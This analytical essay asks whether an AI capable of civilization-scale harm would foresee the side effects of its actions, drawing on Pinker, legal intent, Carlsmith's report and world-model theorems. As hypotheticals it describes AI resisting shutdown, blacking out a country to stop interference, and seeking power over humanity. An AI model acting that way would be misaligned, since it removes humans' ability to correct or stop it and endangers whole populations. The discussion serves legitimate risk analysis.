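# Whether the power to cause catastrophe brings the knowledge to foresee side effects

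## The argument that an agent able to do vast harm would foresee its side effects

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) fear that a powerful system will wreck human society by accident while pursuing some ordinary goal. One reply is that an agent would need to understand the world very well to damage a whole civilization, and that an agent with that much understanding would foresee the damage. (An agent is anything that acts to bring about a goal, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software.) If this is right, any agent able to cause a catastrophe would also know enough to avoid causing one by accident.

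Examples support both sides. A planner who sets out to bring down a country has to know how food reaches the cities, which officials people will obey in an emergency, how fast the neighbours would send help and what the army would do. Having worked all that out, he could hardly claim to be surprised when hospital patients died. But a programmer who finds a flaw in common software and writes a program to exploit it may understand the flaw completely without knowing that hospitals run the software, or what happens on a ward when the computers stop. Her program could still do a good deal of harm, and the effects on hospitals would surprise her.

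The reply works if every agent capable of the worst harm resembles the planner. It is unclear how much harm an agent like the programmer could do.

### Pinker's version

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made the argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* adapts. He repeated it, with small changes of wording, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He was responding to the value-alignment problem, the worry that an AI will follow its own literal reading of a goal people give it, even if doing so harms everything else they want. In his examples, an AI told to keep up the water level behind a dam floods a town, one told to make paper clips turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips, including human bodies, and one told to make people happy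 puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because they depend on two combinations of traits that he considers impossible. The builders would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. The machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains and transmute elements, yet so "imbecilic" that it caused havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

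Only the second combination bears on foresight, and it does not depend on the first, which has held up poorly. In September 2026 Pinker returned to the subject in a public letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's report *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly.

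"Blunders of misunderstanding" can mean two things. A machine might misread what its user wanted, like the television robot in Popular Science that hears "Kill the light" and shoots the lamp. Or it might grasp the request and fail to see what carrying it out would do to everyone else. The argument about foresight concerns the failure to see consequences. (Pinker's own dam floods the town because the AI does not care who drowns, which is a third kind of trouble: critics reply to him that an AI may know and not care.)

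The contrast rests on Pinker's view of intelligence, which he defines in a blog exchange, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Using information means computing with the laws that govern the world, including cause and effect. Attaining a goal means balancing several goals that trade off against one another. On this definition, a machine that made paper clips out of people would not be intelligent. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces a passage in which he calls such a machine "artificially stupid".

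A definition of intelligence cannot establish the conclusion by itself. A machine that can turn matter into paper clips is just as dangerous if we refuse to call it intelligent. The argument also depends on the factual claim that whatever gives an agent the power to do vast harm also gives it knowledge of the side effects of its actions, and that the agent then uses that knowledge. This claim has four steps.

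1. Vast harm takes a rich causal model.
2. The same model covers the side effects.
3. The agent consults the model.
4. The agent acts on what it finds.

### What each step needs

"Vast" in step 1 means harm large enough to threaten the functioning of society as a whole, rather than only one firm, city or network. A week-long blackout in one city would not qualify, because the rest of the country could repair the damage. A year-long blackout across a continent would, because no unaffected region of the continent would be left to make repairs.

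A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict the effects of its actions. It can be explicit, as in a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves, or implicit, as in a cyclist who leans correctly into bends but cannot explain why.

A causal model is more demanding, because it must represent which things affect which and predict what happens when someone deliberately changes one of them. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, so an observer who sees a low reading can expect rain. But pushing the needle down with a finger brings no rain, because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, but the needle affects neither the weather nor the pressure. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention and is written do(X = x) to distinguish it from merely seeing that X has the value x. The probability of a storm given a low reading, P(storm | reading = low), is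 high, while P(storm | do(reading = low)) is just the ordinary chance of a storm on any day. A record of past readings and storms is enough to estimate the first probability, but anyone deciding what to change needs the second kind.

Step 1 holds only if narrow competence is not enough to cause civilization-scale harm. Narrow competence is skill at producing one kind of result without knowing what that result does to the wider system. A logger may be able to fell any tree on a hillside without knowing that the roots hold the soil in place above a village. The programmer with her software flaw is another example. If narrow competence, combined with luck or a process that grows by itself, can cause harm on that scale, then an agent can do vast harm with a poor model, and the other three steps don't apply to it.

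Step 2 concerns what the model contains. A side effect is a result of an action that is neither part of the agent's goal nor a means to it. When a farmer sprays a field to kill beetles, the dead beetles are the goal, the poison on the leaves is the means, and the dead bees are a side effect, even if the farmer expected them. For step 2 to hold, the knowledge that let the farmer kill beetles must also cover the spray's effect on bees.

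Foreseeing every catastrophic side effect is harder than Pinker's contrast suggests. An agent needs only one working route to reach its goal, but to avoid a catastrophic accident it must notice every way its plan could cause one. If a plan could go disastrously wrong in twenty separate ways, and the agent has an independent 95% chance of spotting each, it will spot all twenty only about 36% of the time. Errors about side effects may also be harder to correct than errors about the goal. A farmer who picks the wrong spray sees live beetles the next morning and tries another. If the spray kills the beetles but also harms bees, the farmer sees that it worked, and the bees may take a season to disappear.

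Step 3 concerns whether the agent uses what it knows. Foresight means predicting a consequence, at least as a serious risk, before acting. A driver who slows down outside a school because a child might run out has foreseen the danger without knowing which child, or whether there will be one. The standard has to be this modest because, as Pinker himself grants in the exchange that Aaronson published, no physical system has clairvoyance "down to the last butterfly wing-flap". But an agent can know a relevant fact without considering it before it acts. If someone asked the programmer over dinner whether hospitals use the software she has been studying, she might say that of course they do, though nothing in her work had made her think about it. For step 3 to hold, the agent must use its model to check for side effects before acting, and the check must be feasible in the time available.

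For step 4 to hold, the agent must count the predicted harm as a reason against the plan, give it enough weight to affect its decision, and still be able to stop. The step fails if the agent foresees the harm but does not care, or if it cares but someone else has already started the plan.

The argument works only if all four steps hold, so doubts about them add up. If each step is 90% likely to hold, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 66%.

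### The argument at its strongest

Pinker's contrast is easy to reject as it stands, because he gives no reason why skill at transmuting elements should bring any other kind of sense. A better case starts from how hard it is to change the world on a large scale. *Enlightenment Now* quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam on a super-intelligent AI that has just designed a faster chip for itself. To manufacture the chip, the AI needs fabrication plants, a great deal of energy, materials from all over the world, and buildings with airlocks and filters. "The real world has gotten in the way", Naam concludes. He was writing about runaway self-improvement, but the point also applies to destruction. Societies have stockpiles, spare capacity, police forces, rival suppliers and people who repair damage. To overcome all this, an agent would have to take a long series of actions, many of them against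 opposition.

Small chances of failure at each step add up over a long plan. A plan with fifty steps, each with a 95% chance of working, succeeds about 8% of the time. At 99% a step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the agent gets one try at each. An agent that could try again would do better, but to retry sensibly it must find out why the first attempt failed, which also takes a causal model. So an agent that regularly carries out large plans against resistance must have a causal model that is accurate about much of the world, including how people behave.

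Predicting resistance also helps an agent foresee side effects, because much of the resistance comes from people the plan would hurt. An agent that wants to raise the water behind a dam has to expect objections from the town below, which requires knowing that the water would reach the town. An agent that predicts likely opposition well can therefore get a fair idea of the damage with little extra work.

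The agent's model of the world would include harms that would obstruct the agent before it finished, but it need not include harms that build up slowly, fall on people who cannot object, or appear only once the goal is safely reached. The whole argument also depends on the agent having to do the work itself, step by step. If a small action sets off something that then spreads on its own, the agent needs only a few steps instead of fifty, and a less detailed model is enough.

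An argument by Pinker's opponent, Alexander, gives a second reason to think that an agent good enough for step 1 would know the world well in general. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he argues that the abilities of AI systems rise together. He observes that the systems best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills. He cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto which found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test. If that pattern extends to knowledge of consequences, a system able to plan on a vast scale would probably also know about hospitals, bees and towns below dams.

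Pinker cannot easily use this support, because he denies that intelligence is one thing that an agent can have more or less of. In *Tech Prophecy* he calls it "a contraption of gadgets", separate modules that each know how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. Different problems take different kinds of knowledge, he writes, and a real thinker acquires knowledge by engaging with the world "one domain at a time". On that account, a system could have a superb module for chemistry and none for human welfare. It would then be both brilliant and imbecilic, the combination he declares absurd. His theory of intelligence therefore weakens step 2, which is supported by Alexander's theory even though Alexander offers it to show that AI is dangerous.

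The evidence favours Alexander on the broad question. Pinker's 2019 description of every AI system as an "idiot savant", with little ability outside the problems it was set up to solve, does not fit the general models of 2026. But the 80% figure compares systems with one another on human-written tests. It supports expecting a system that is better at chemistry to be better at medicine too, but it does not establish that a system strong enough in chemistry to be dangerous has learned enough medicine to be careful. The remaining fifth of the variation also leaves room for gaps. Alexander accepts that present systems are "spiky", far better at some things than at others, and expects their weak spots to pass human level eventually, but an agent could become able to do vast harm before then.

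### What the conclusion would establish

If all four steps held, a highly capable agent would be unlikely to cause an incidental catastrophe, meaning one that is a side effect of pursuing something else. The risk of accident would lie mostly with agents of middling ability, whose limited power would keep their accidents below civilization scale. Growing capability would then help protect against accidents.

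The first three steps alone give a much weaker result. The agent would foresee the catastrophe, but might accept it as a side effect and go ahead anyway. The flood would not be a blunder, but it would do the town the same damage.

Even the full argument does not cover deliberate harm. The planner at the beginning has an excellent causal model, consults it constantly and acts on what he finds, and he is trying to bring the country down. Pinker has a separate argument against the fear of a machine with such aims, that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argues that natural selection gave humans both intelligence and a drive to dominate, but a designed system could have the intelligence without the drive. Whether or not this is right, it doesn't affect whether capable agents foresee their accidents, and it doesn't address people who already want to do harm and have an AI to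 help them. According to IT之家, the risks that Pinker takes seriously in his 2026 letter are bioterrorism and cyberattacks, which are deliberate, and AI agents that act without adequate constraints.

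## Intending a catastrophe and causing one by accident

Step 1 of the argument, that causing vast harm requires a rich causal model, is much more plausible for an agent that is trying to cause the harm than for one that isn't. An agent that wants a catastrophe C has to find a plan for which P(C | do(plan)) is high. Very few plans meet that condition, and the agent can recognise one only if it knows how each step leads to the next and how people will respond. An agent that causes a catastrophe by accident doesn't search for such a plan. It picks an action for some other reason, and the catastrophe is a side effect.

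### Telling the two apart

An agent may expect a side effect as confidently as it expects its goal, so expectation alone cannot separate an intended catastrophe from an incidental one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Bob intended the payment, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

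The test also counts means as intended. A robot that stops people from switching it off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stop them, because it could skip that step if its survival were guaranteed. By the same reasoning, an AI that blacked out a country to prevent people from interfering with the AI would intend the blackout, even if it had no hostility toward the country.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In another of their examples, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis has killed the man he wanted to kill, but by accident. Similarly, an agent could want a catastrophe and cause one without having understood how to bring one about.

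Some classifications define intent by expectation. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which compiles 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents, classifies a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. By that definition, Bob wrecked Alice's car intentionally. Pinker's argument implies that a capable agent will expect its side effects whether or not it aims at them, so it is useful to distinguish aim from expectation.

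### How often a long plan works

If a plan to bring down a country has ten necessary steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole plan works about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If each step works half the time, the plan works about 0.1% of the time. The agent needs a success rate of about 93% at each step to have an even chance overall, and about 99% to have a 90% chance.

These figures, like the earlier ones for a fifty-step plan, assume independent steps and a single try at each. With two independent tries at each coin-flip step, the plan works about 6% of the time, and with five it works about 73%. A patient agent could therefore do without much knowledge if failure did it no harm and it could tell when a step had worked. But a failed attempt against a country usually warns the defenders. If their growing alarm cut the chance of success by five points at each step, from 95% at the first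 to 50% at the tenth, the plan would work about 3% of the time.

A plan is more likely to work if its steps tend to succeed or fail together. If the country is equally likely to be stable or collapsing, and each of the plan's ten steps works 90% of the time in a collapsing country and 10% of the time in a stable one, each step still works half the time on average. But the whole plan works about 17% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the steps were independent. An agent that happens to strike while the country is collapsing therefore needs less skill.

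An agent can also intend a result it thinks it is unlikely to achieve. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but hits. The law treats the killing as intended, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. If a thousand groups independently tried the plan with the 0.1% chance, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. *Risks from AI Overview Summary* notes that where many people have a powerful technology, "it only takes one actor" to do serious harm.

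But 50% a step is a high estimate for an ignorant group. At 20% a step, the plan works about once in ten million attempts, and if a thousand groups each tried it once, the chance that any would succeed is about one in ten thousand. So step 1 of the argument looks sound for any single agent that can reliably cause a catastrophe on purpose, and fairly sound for a large number of incompetent agents.

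### How often many small chances go wrong

If an agent with no interest in catastrophe performs a million independent actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a disaster, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 63%. For n independent actions with a small chance p each, this chance is approximately 1 − e^(−np). At the same one-in-a-million risk, a hundred thousand actions give about 10% and three million give about 95%. Ashton makes the same point about automation, where a machine can repeat an action often enough to turn a tiny chance of a bad outcome into a high one.

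The agent in this example can cause a disaster without knowing anything about disasters, but it would need to know a lot to avoid one. The planner did well with steps that worked 90% of the time, whereas an agent that is to be safe over a million actions must tell a one-in-a-million danger from no danger. Its own experience will hardly help, because after a hundred thousand actions that each carry a one-in-a-million risk, it still has a 90% chance of having seen nothing go wrong. It would have to reason from how things work, as people do when they put out a cigarette at a petrol pump without ever having seen one explode.

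The 63% depends on the actions being independent. Suppose instead that a program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a hidden fault, and that a faulty program sets off a disaster once in a thousand uses. Any given use still has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. But the chance of at least one disaster in a million uses is only 0.1%, because 999 times out of 1,000 the program has no fault. If it does have the fault, a million uses cause about a thousand disasters. In both cases, the average number of disasters per million uses is one.

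Whether correlation is better depends on how big each disaster is. If one is enough to wreck society, correlation cuts the risk from 63% to 0.1%. If each is only a blackout in one city, a country can usually cope with one at a time. With independent actions, it would practically never face a hundred at once, but with a shared fault, it would face about a thousand at once in 0.1% of cases. Copies of one AI model are likely to share their faults, so their accidents may be closer to the shared-fault pattern.

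The calculation also assumes that nobody learns from the first disaster, which is reasonable only if the first is too large to recover from. The one-in-a-million figure is an illustration, and it is far too high for the things people ordinarily do. If a billion people had each taken one action a day for a century, they would have taken about 36 trillion actions. If each action had carried even a one-in-ten-trillion chance of ending civilization, the chance of civilization surviving the century would have been about 3%. Its survival suggests that ordinary actions are safer than that, but is no guide to the risk of actions of a kind nobody has taken before.

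### The legal grades of fault

Criminal courts have long had to sort people by what they expected to happen. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US state laws, has four grades of fault. These can serve as a scale of foresight, with a fifth level added for harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee.

| Grade | State of mind | Case | Step that fails |
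|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | The planner who sets out to bring down a country | None; the argument does not cover deliberate harm |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Bob and Alice's car | Step 4 |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The makers of NotPetya, a self-spreading program of 2017 that crippled firms far from its target | Step 4 |
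| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | The programmer who never thought about hospitals | Step 3, or step 2 if she lacked the knowledge |
| No fault | Nobody could reasonably expect the person to be aware | A traveller who carries a disease that doctors have not yet discovered | Step 2 |

If the first three steps of Pinker's argument held, the bottom two rows would be empty for highly capable agents, but the rows for knowledge and recklessness could still be full.

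Under the Code, proof of a higher grade also establishes the lower ones, but purpose, the highest grade, doesn't require the most foresight. The long-range assassin acts with purpose but expects to miss, while Bob is sure what will happen to the car, though that isn't his aim.

A harder case in English law is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers, and their deaths are not certain when he acts because the bomb may well fail. Ashton reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, said in 1993 that the man intends the deaths if he knows that they would follow in the ordinary course of events if his plan succeeded. On that reasoning, an AI whose scheme for raising a reservoir is unlikely to succeed foresees the flood if it knows that success would put the town under water.

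The worse the possible outcome, the smaller the risk that counts as reckless. Ashton points out that a 0.5% risk of a death matters far more than a 0.5% risk of a broken window. The same reasoning applies to much smaller risks. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people kills a thousand people on average. An agent that knew this and went ahead for an ordinary benefit would be reckless, even though most people ignore one-in-a-million risks every day.

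Discussions of AI risk often use only two categories, accident and misuse, which leaves out the cases in between. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online post, objects that "accident" suggests an unpredictable effect, when careless deployment by people who should have known better is more likely. Some commenters proposed "recklessness" or "gross negligence" instead. Others replied that engineers call plane crashes accidents without excusing anyone. That is true, but the word still doesn't specify what the people involved expected.

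The decision tree in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide harms from AI, has more branches. It separates systems whose effects are bigger than their creators expected, systems meant to have a large effect that turn out worse than expected, systems whose creators are wilfully indifferent to side effects, and systems deliberately used as weapons. The first branch is the difficult one for step 1, because the creators expected no major effect, good or bad, though the system itself might have foreseen one.

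Ashton expects algorithms to commit what would be crimes more often as side effects than as aims. He also notes that algorithms that learn by trial and error without a model of their surroundings may predict no outcomes. Under a test based on what the agent itself foresaw, such an algorithm could be neither knowing nor reckless, however much harm it did. Agents built on language models, by contrast, have absorbed a great deal about what is dangerous, but *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports gaps between knowing of a risk, spotting it in a particular case and acting on it.

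Legal writers disagree about how far the people behind an AI share its knowledge. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer who trains a system on data reflecting a known risk cannot claim ignorance of that risk. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) would class a company as reckless if it deployed a high-stakes system without any procedure for validating it. Users are harder to blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and that negligence requires harm the user could have foreseen. A catastrophe could therefore occur because the AI didn't use relevant knowledge that its user lacked but would have acted on.

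### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith identifies three properties of the AI systems he thinks could permanently disempower humanity.

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking or persuasion.
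- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness is roughly whether a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop humans turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, fails the test because it plans its moves but models only the board. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

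The conditions support step 1 for intended catastrophes. Seizing power over humans who resist requires planning a long chain of actions, and strategic awareness is a causal model of exactly the things that could break that chain. It need not cover much else. A system might predict very well how governments would respond to a bid for power but know little about soil or bees.

Carlsmith says he is examining one version of the worry among several, so his list should not be read as a set of conditions for every AI catastrophe. Humans can supply the planning and the awareness. For example, an intelligence agency could have a system that is superb at hacking and persuasion but has no plans of its own. The staff would choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and work out how to respond to countermeasures. The system would need only advanced capability, which may well arrive before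 planning and awareness do.

Taken together, the agency and its machine do have all three properties, so the catastrophe still took a rich causal model, and step 1 holds for deliberate harm. But that model is divided between them. The staff know what their rivals will do and the machine knows how to get into a network, but neither may have connected the network with the water supply it controls. Together they can know enough to carry out the plan without any one of them being in a position to foresee its side effects. Human direction does have drawbacks for the attacker, since people can supervise only so many machines, and investigators may find the traffic between the people and the machines.

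### Why most accidents stay small

The best reply on Pinker's side is that civilization-scale accidents are hard to cause, even though smaller ones are easy. Planes crash and nuclear plants melt down, and society carries on. Carlsmith gives this as a reason for concentrating on systems that seek power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist cleanup. Similarly, a system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not resist people's attempts to stop it. He finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to notice, contain and correct such a problem before it grew too large.

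The arithmetic of the ten-step plan supports him. An accident also has to get past a series of barriers, such as alarms, spare equipment, emergency crews and neighbouring regions that can send help. If there are ten barriers and each fails 10% of the time, one accident in ten billion gets past them all, and the chance that any of a million accidents does so is one in ten thousand. A deliberate attacker can look for the place where the barriers are weakest, while an accident faces the barriers wherever it happens to occur. A deliberate attempt is therefore more dangerous than an accident, and accidents can rival deliberate harm only because there are so many more of them.

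That calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently, and often they don't. A power cut can silence the alarms, stop the pumps and strand the emergency crews all at once. People also build barriers against the harms they have thought of, so there may be fewer than ten against an unforeseen side effect.

Containment can also fail because there is no single event to contain. Greenhouse gases build up from billions of separate actions, none of which is catastrophic on its own. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* compares most of the extreme risk from AI to climate change for this reason, and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios in which humanity dies out without any one person or machine causing it. No participant needs to understand the whole process, though many may know quite well where it is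 heading.

Unless its harm accumulates slowly, an accident can reach civilization scale only if something makes it grow, such as a harm that copies itself or a failure that sets off another. Carlsmith allows for this in a footnote. He calls pathogens and computer viruses a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than contamination is, but adds that they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. That lack is the problem for step 1, because a pathogen can get past many barriers without a plan, and the person who let it out need not have had one either.

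## What the theorems linking competence to world models prove

Step 1 of the argument claims that an agent needs a rich causal model to do vast harm, and step 2 claims that the same model covers the side effects. Since 2024 several researchers have proved theorems linking ability to this kind of knowledge. Each shows that if an agent is capable enough, an observer could rebuild a model of the agent's world just by watching which options it chooses. The theorems support both steps for an agent that is good at almost everything. For an agent with narrower abilities, they cover much less and leave out many side effects.

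### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. If the title were literally true, it would give Pinker much of the support he needs, because an agent that could steer a whole society would have to contain a model of it.

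The theorem proves much less. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that it shows, under several strong assumptions, that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule, always taking the same action in the same state. People interpret this rule as a model because it pairs each state with an action. But a rule can pair every state with the same action. For example, a watchman who always keeps a gate locked keeps the yard empty whatever happens in the street, and his rule contains no information about the street.

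A better theorem must require more of the agent than one steady result. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) requires it to do one task well in many altered versions of its world. In another paper, Richens and colleagues require it to pursue many different goals in a single world.

### One task in many altered worlds

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, describe the world as a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from X to Y means X affects Y. The probability that a variable takes a given value depends on the variables that point to it. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score, called its utility.

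Someone then intervenes on the world. For example, they might set a variable to a certain value, add a fixed amount to it, swap true for false, or choose randomly among such changes with given probabilities. The agent learns which change has occurred but gets no practice in the altered world. Its regret is the average score of the best possible policy minus the average score of its own. The theorem assumes that this regret stays below some number δ after every such intervention, including the random ones.

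In one example, a doctor who sorts patients by risk moves to a ward where everyone has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She cannot experiment on the patients to find out what has changed. To keep sorting them well, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

An observer can work out what such an agent knows by finding the exact mixture of interventions at which its best decision changes. In a simplified case, a gardener bets each morning on whether a neighbour's lawn is wet or dry, and scores 1 if she is right. The neighbour switches his sprinkler off and tells her that he will hose the lawn on a certain share of mornings, chosen at random. Suppose she bets on dry when the share is small and changes to wet when it reaches 37.5%. The two bets must be equally good at that point, so if P is the chance that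 an unhosed lawn is wet, 0.375 + 0.625P = 0.5, and P is 0.2.

The neighbour then leaves the sprinkler on and covers the lawn on some mornings to keep it dry. The gardener starts by betting on wet and changes to dry when the share of covered mornings reaches about 44%. At that point 0.556P = 0.5, so P is 0.9. We can work out from her bets that P(wet | do(sprinkler = off)) is 0.2 and P(wet | do(sprinkler = on)) is 0.9, although she never stated a probability. Because the neighbour set the sprinkler himself, the difference cannot come from something else that affects both the sprinkler and the lawn, such as the weather.

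Richens and Everitt prove that choices of this kind determine the arrows and probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly, including variables the agent never observes. If the agent is optimal, the reconstruction is exact. If it has some regret δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and the reconstruction may miss weak arrows. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with two hidden variables, and compared the recovered arrows and probabilities with the true ones at different levels of regret.

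They also prove the converse, that given an accurate causal model, one can find good policies for any other score that depends on the same variables, with no further data. An agent that had learned to predict harvests could in principle use the same model to protect the soil, if the model included the soil. This is the best formal support for step 2, because it means that knowledge acquired for one purpose can be used for others.

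### Which side effects the 2024 theorem covers

Richens and Everitt do not discuss catastrophes, so what follows is an inference from the conditions of their proof. Their theorem covers only the causes of the agent's utility. An apple farmer who could keep his yield high after any change to the orchard would need to know about bees, because they affect his crop. A barley farmer does not need bees, so he can have zero regret without knowing that his spray kills them. His neighbour's apples need the bees, but the loss of those apples does not lower his utility.

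If the farmer's score also included the neighbour's apples, he would then need a model of the bees to do well in every altered world. So under the theorem, what an agent must know depends on what it is trying to achieve. Pinker's argument goes from knowledge in step 2 to care in step 4, but in the theorem an agent must know about an effect because it already cares about it. An indifferent agent may also know about the effect, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

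The theorem also applies only to tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its score through the environment. Forecasting the weather is such a task, because the forecast doesn't change the weather, but running a factory is not. In such tasks, the decision affects none of the score's other causes. Since the theorem recovers only the causes of the score, it recovers none of the decision's effects on the world. For example, the gardener has to know how the sprinkler affects the lawn, but she doesn't need to know how her bets affect other people.

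Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks where the decision acts through the environment, because the restriction mainly simplifies their proofs. An extension that covered only the causes of the utility would include the agent's means and any side effect that hurt the goal, such as dead bees in an apple orchard. It would still leave out the barley farmer's bees, because they don't affect his crop.

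The theorem also applies only to an agent that does well after interventions on every variable in its environment, and it's doubtful that any person or machine comes close to that. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes would have a less complete model. For example, a firm that can handle any change in prices but not a change in the law would need a causal model of its market, but perhaps only a vague idea of the courts.

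### Many goals in one world

The 2025 theorem concerns actions that change the world, so it is closer to what step 2 needs. Richens and colleagues describe the world as a finite set of states. In each state s the agent chooses an action a, and the world moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent always sees which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some series of actions.

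A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which might be to reach a certain state eventually or to produce a certain outcome with the next action. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps that all have to work, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that every repair step will work with the chance of finding an engineer.

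An agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is called the failure rate. With δ = 0.1, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, a competent agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The definition makes no assumption about how the agent was built or whether it plans.

An observer can find out what a competent agent knows about one transition by giving it a goal that amounts to a bet. Suppose an old pump starts with some probability P each time an operator presses a button. Before pressing it 50 times, she must pull a red lever to commit to at most k starts or a blue lever to commit to more than k. The observer repeats the offer for different values of k. A perfectly competent operator chooses blue while k is low and switches to red near the typical number of starts,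 which is about 50P. If she switches at k = 15, the observer estimates P as 15/50, or 0.3.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the world. An operator who sometimes fails may change a little early or late, because when the two alternatives are almost equally likely, choosing the worse one costs her little. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is nevertheless at most

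√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error bound shrinks as the goals get longer, even for an agent that usually fails. An agent with δ = 0.9, which succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, has the same bound at depth 901 as an agent with δ = 0.1 has at depth 101. This supports step 1 for intended catastrophes. An agent that can carry out a wide range of very long plans, even far less reliably than the best possible agent, must have learned a good deal about how its actions change the world.

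### How accurate the model must be

A goal with fifty tries has depth 101, because each try takes two sub-goals and the opening choice takes one. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound becomes √(2P(1 − P)/90). The last column of the table gives the depth an agent would need, at the same failure rate, for the bound to equal the probability itself.

| True probability P | Largest error at depth 101 | Error as a multiple of P | Depth at which the bound equals P |
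|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | about 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 221 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 4.7 | about 2,200 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 150 | about 2.2 million |

For an outcome that happens half the time, the agent's choices must reflect a probability between about 0.43 and 0.57. But for an outcome that happens once in a thousand times, the bound allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat the outcome as impossible, or as five times as likely as it is.

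For example, if the pump starts once in a thousand tries, the chance that it never starts in 50 tries is about 95%, so the operator should always bet on the lower number. She should make the same bets if it starts once in a hundred tries, since the chance of no start is still 61%. With 50 tries, an optimal operator makes the same bets for every starting probability from zero to about 1.4%. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with a limited horizon or some rate of failure may not learn some unlikely transitions.

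Many accidents are unlikely transitions. The theorem's bound is too loose to distinguish a one-in-a-million danger from no danger unless the agent can handle goals about two million steps deep. Applying the bound to accidents is an inference, since the 2025 paper does not treat catastrophic outcomes separately from others.

It also depends on which goals the observer uses. The proof uses goals about repeated tries of one transition, but the definition of a competent agent covers every goal up to depth n, and some of these give more precise estimates of a rare event's probability. Suppose the world also contains a fair coin. The observer can offer the operator a choice between getting the pump to start on a single try and getting heads ten times in a row, a chance of about one in a thousand. Her choice shows which she treats as more likely. By varying the number of tosses, the observer can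 find P to within a factor of about two and a half if δ is 0.1. Even for a one-in-a-million event, twenty tosses are enough, and that goal has a depth of only 41.

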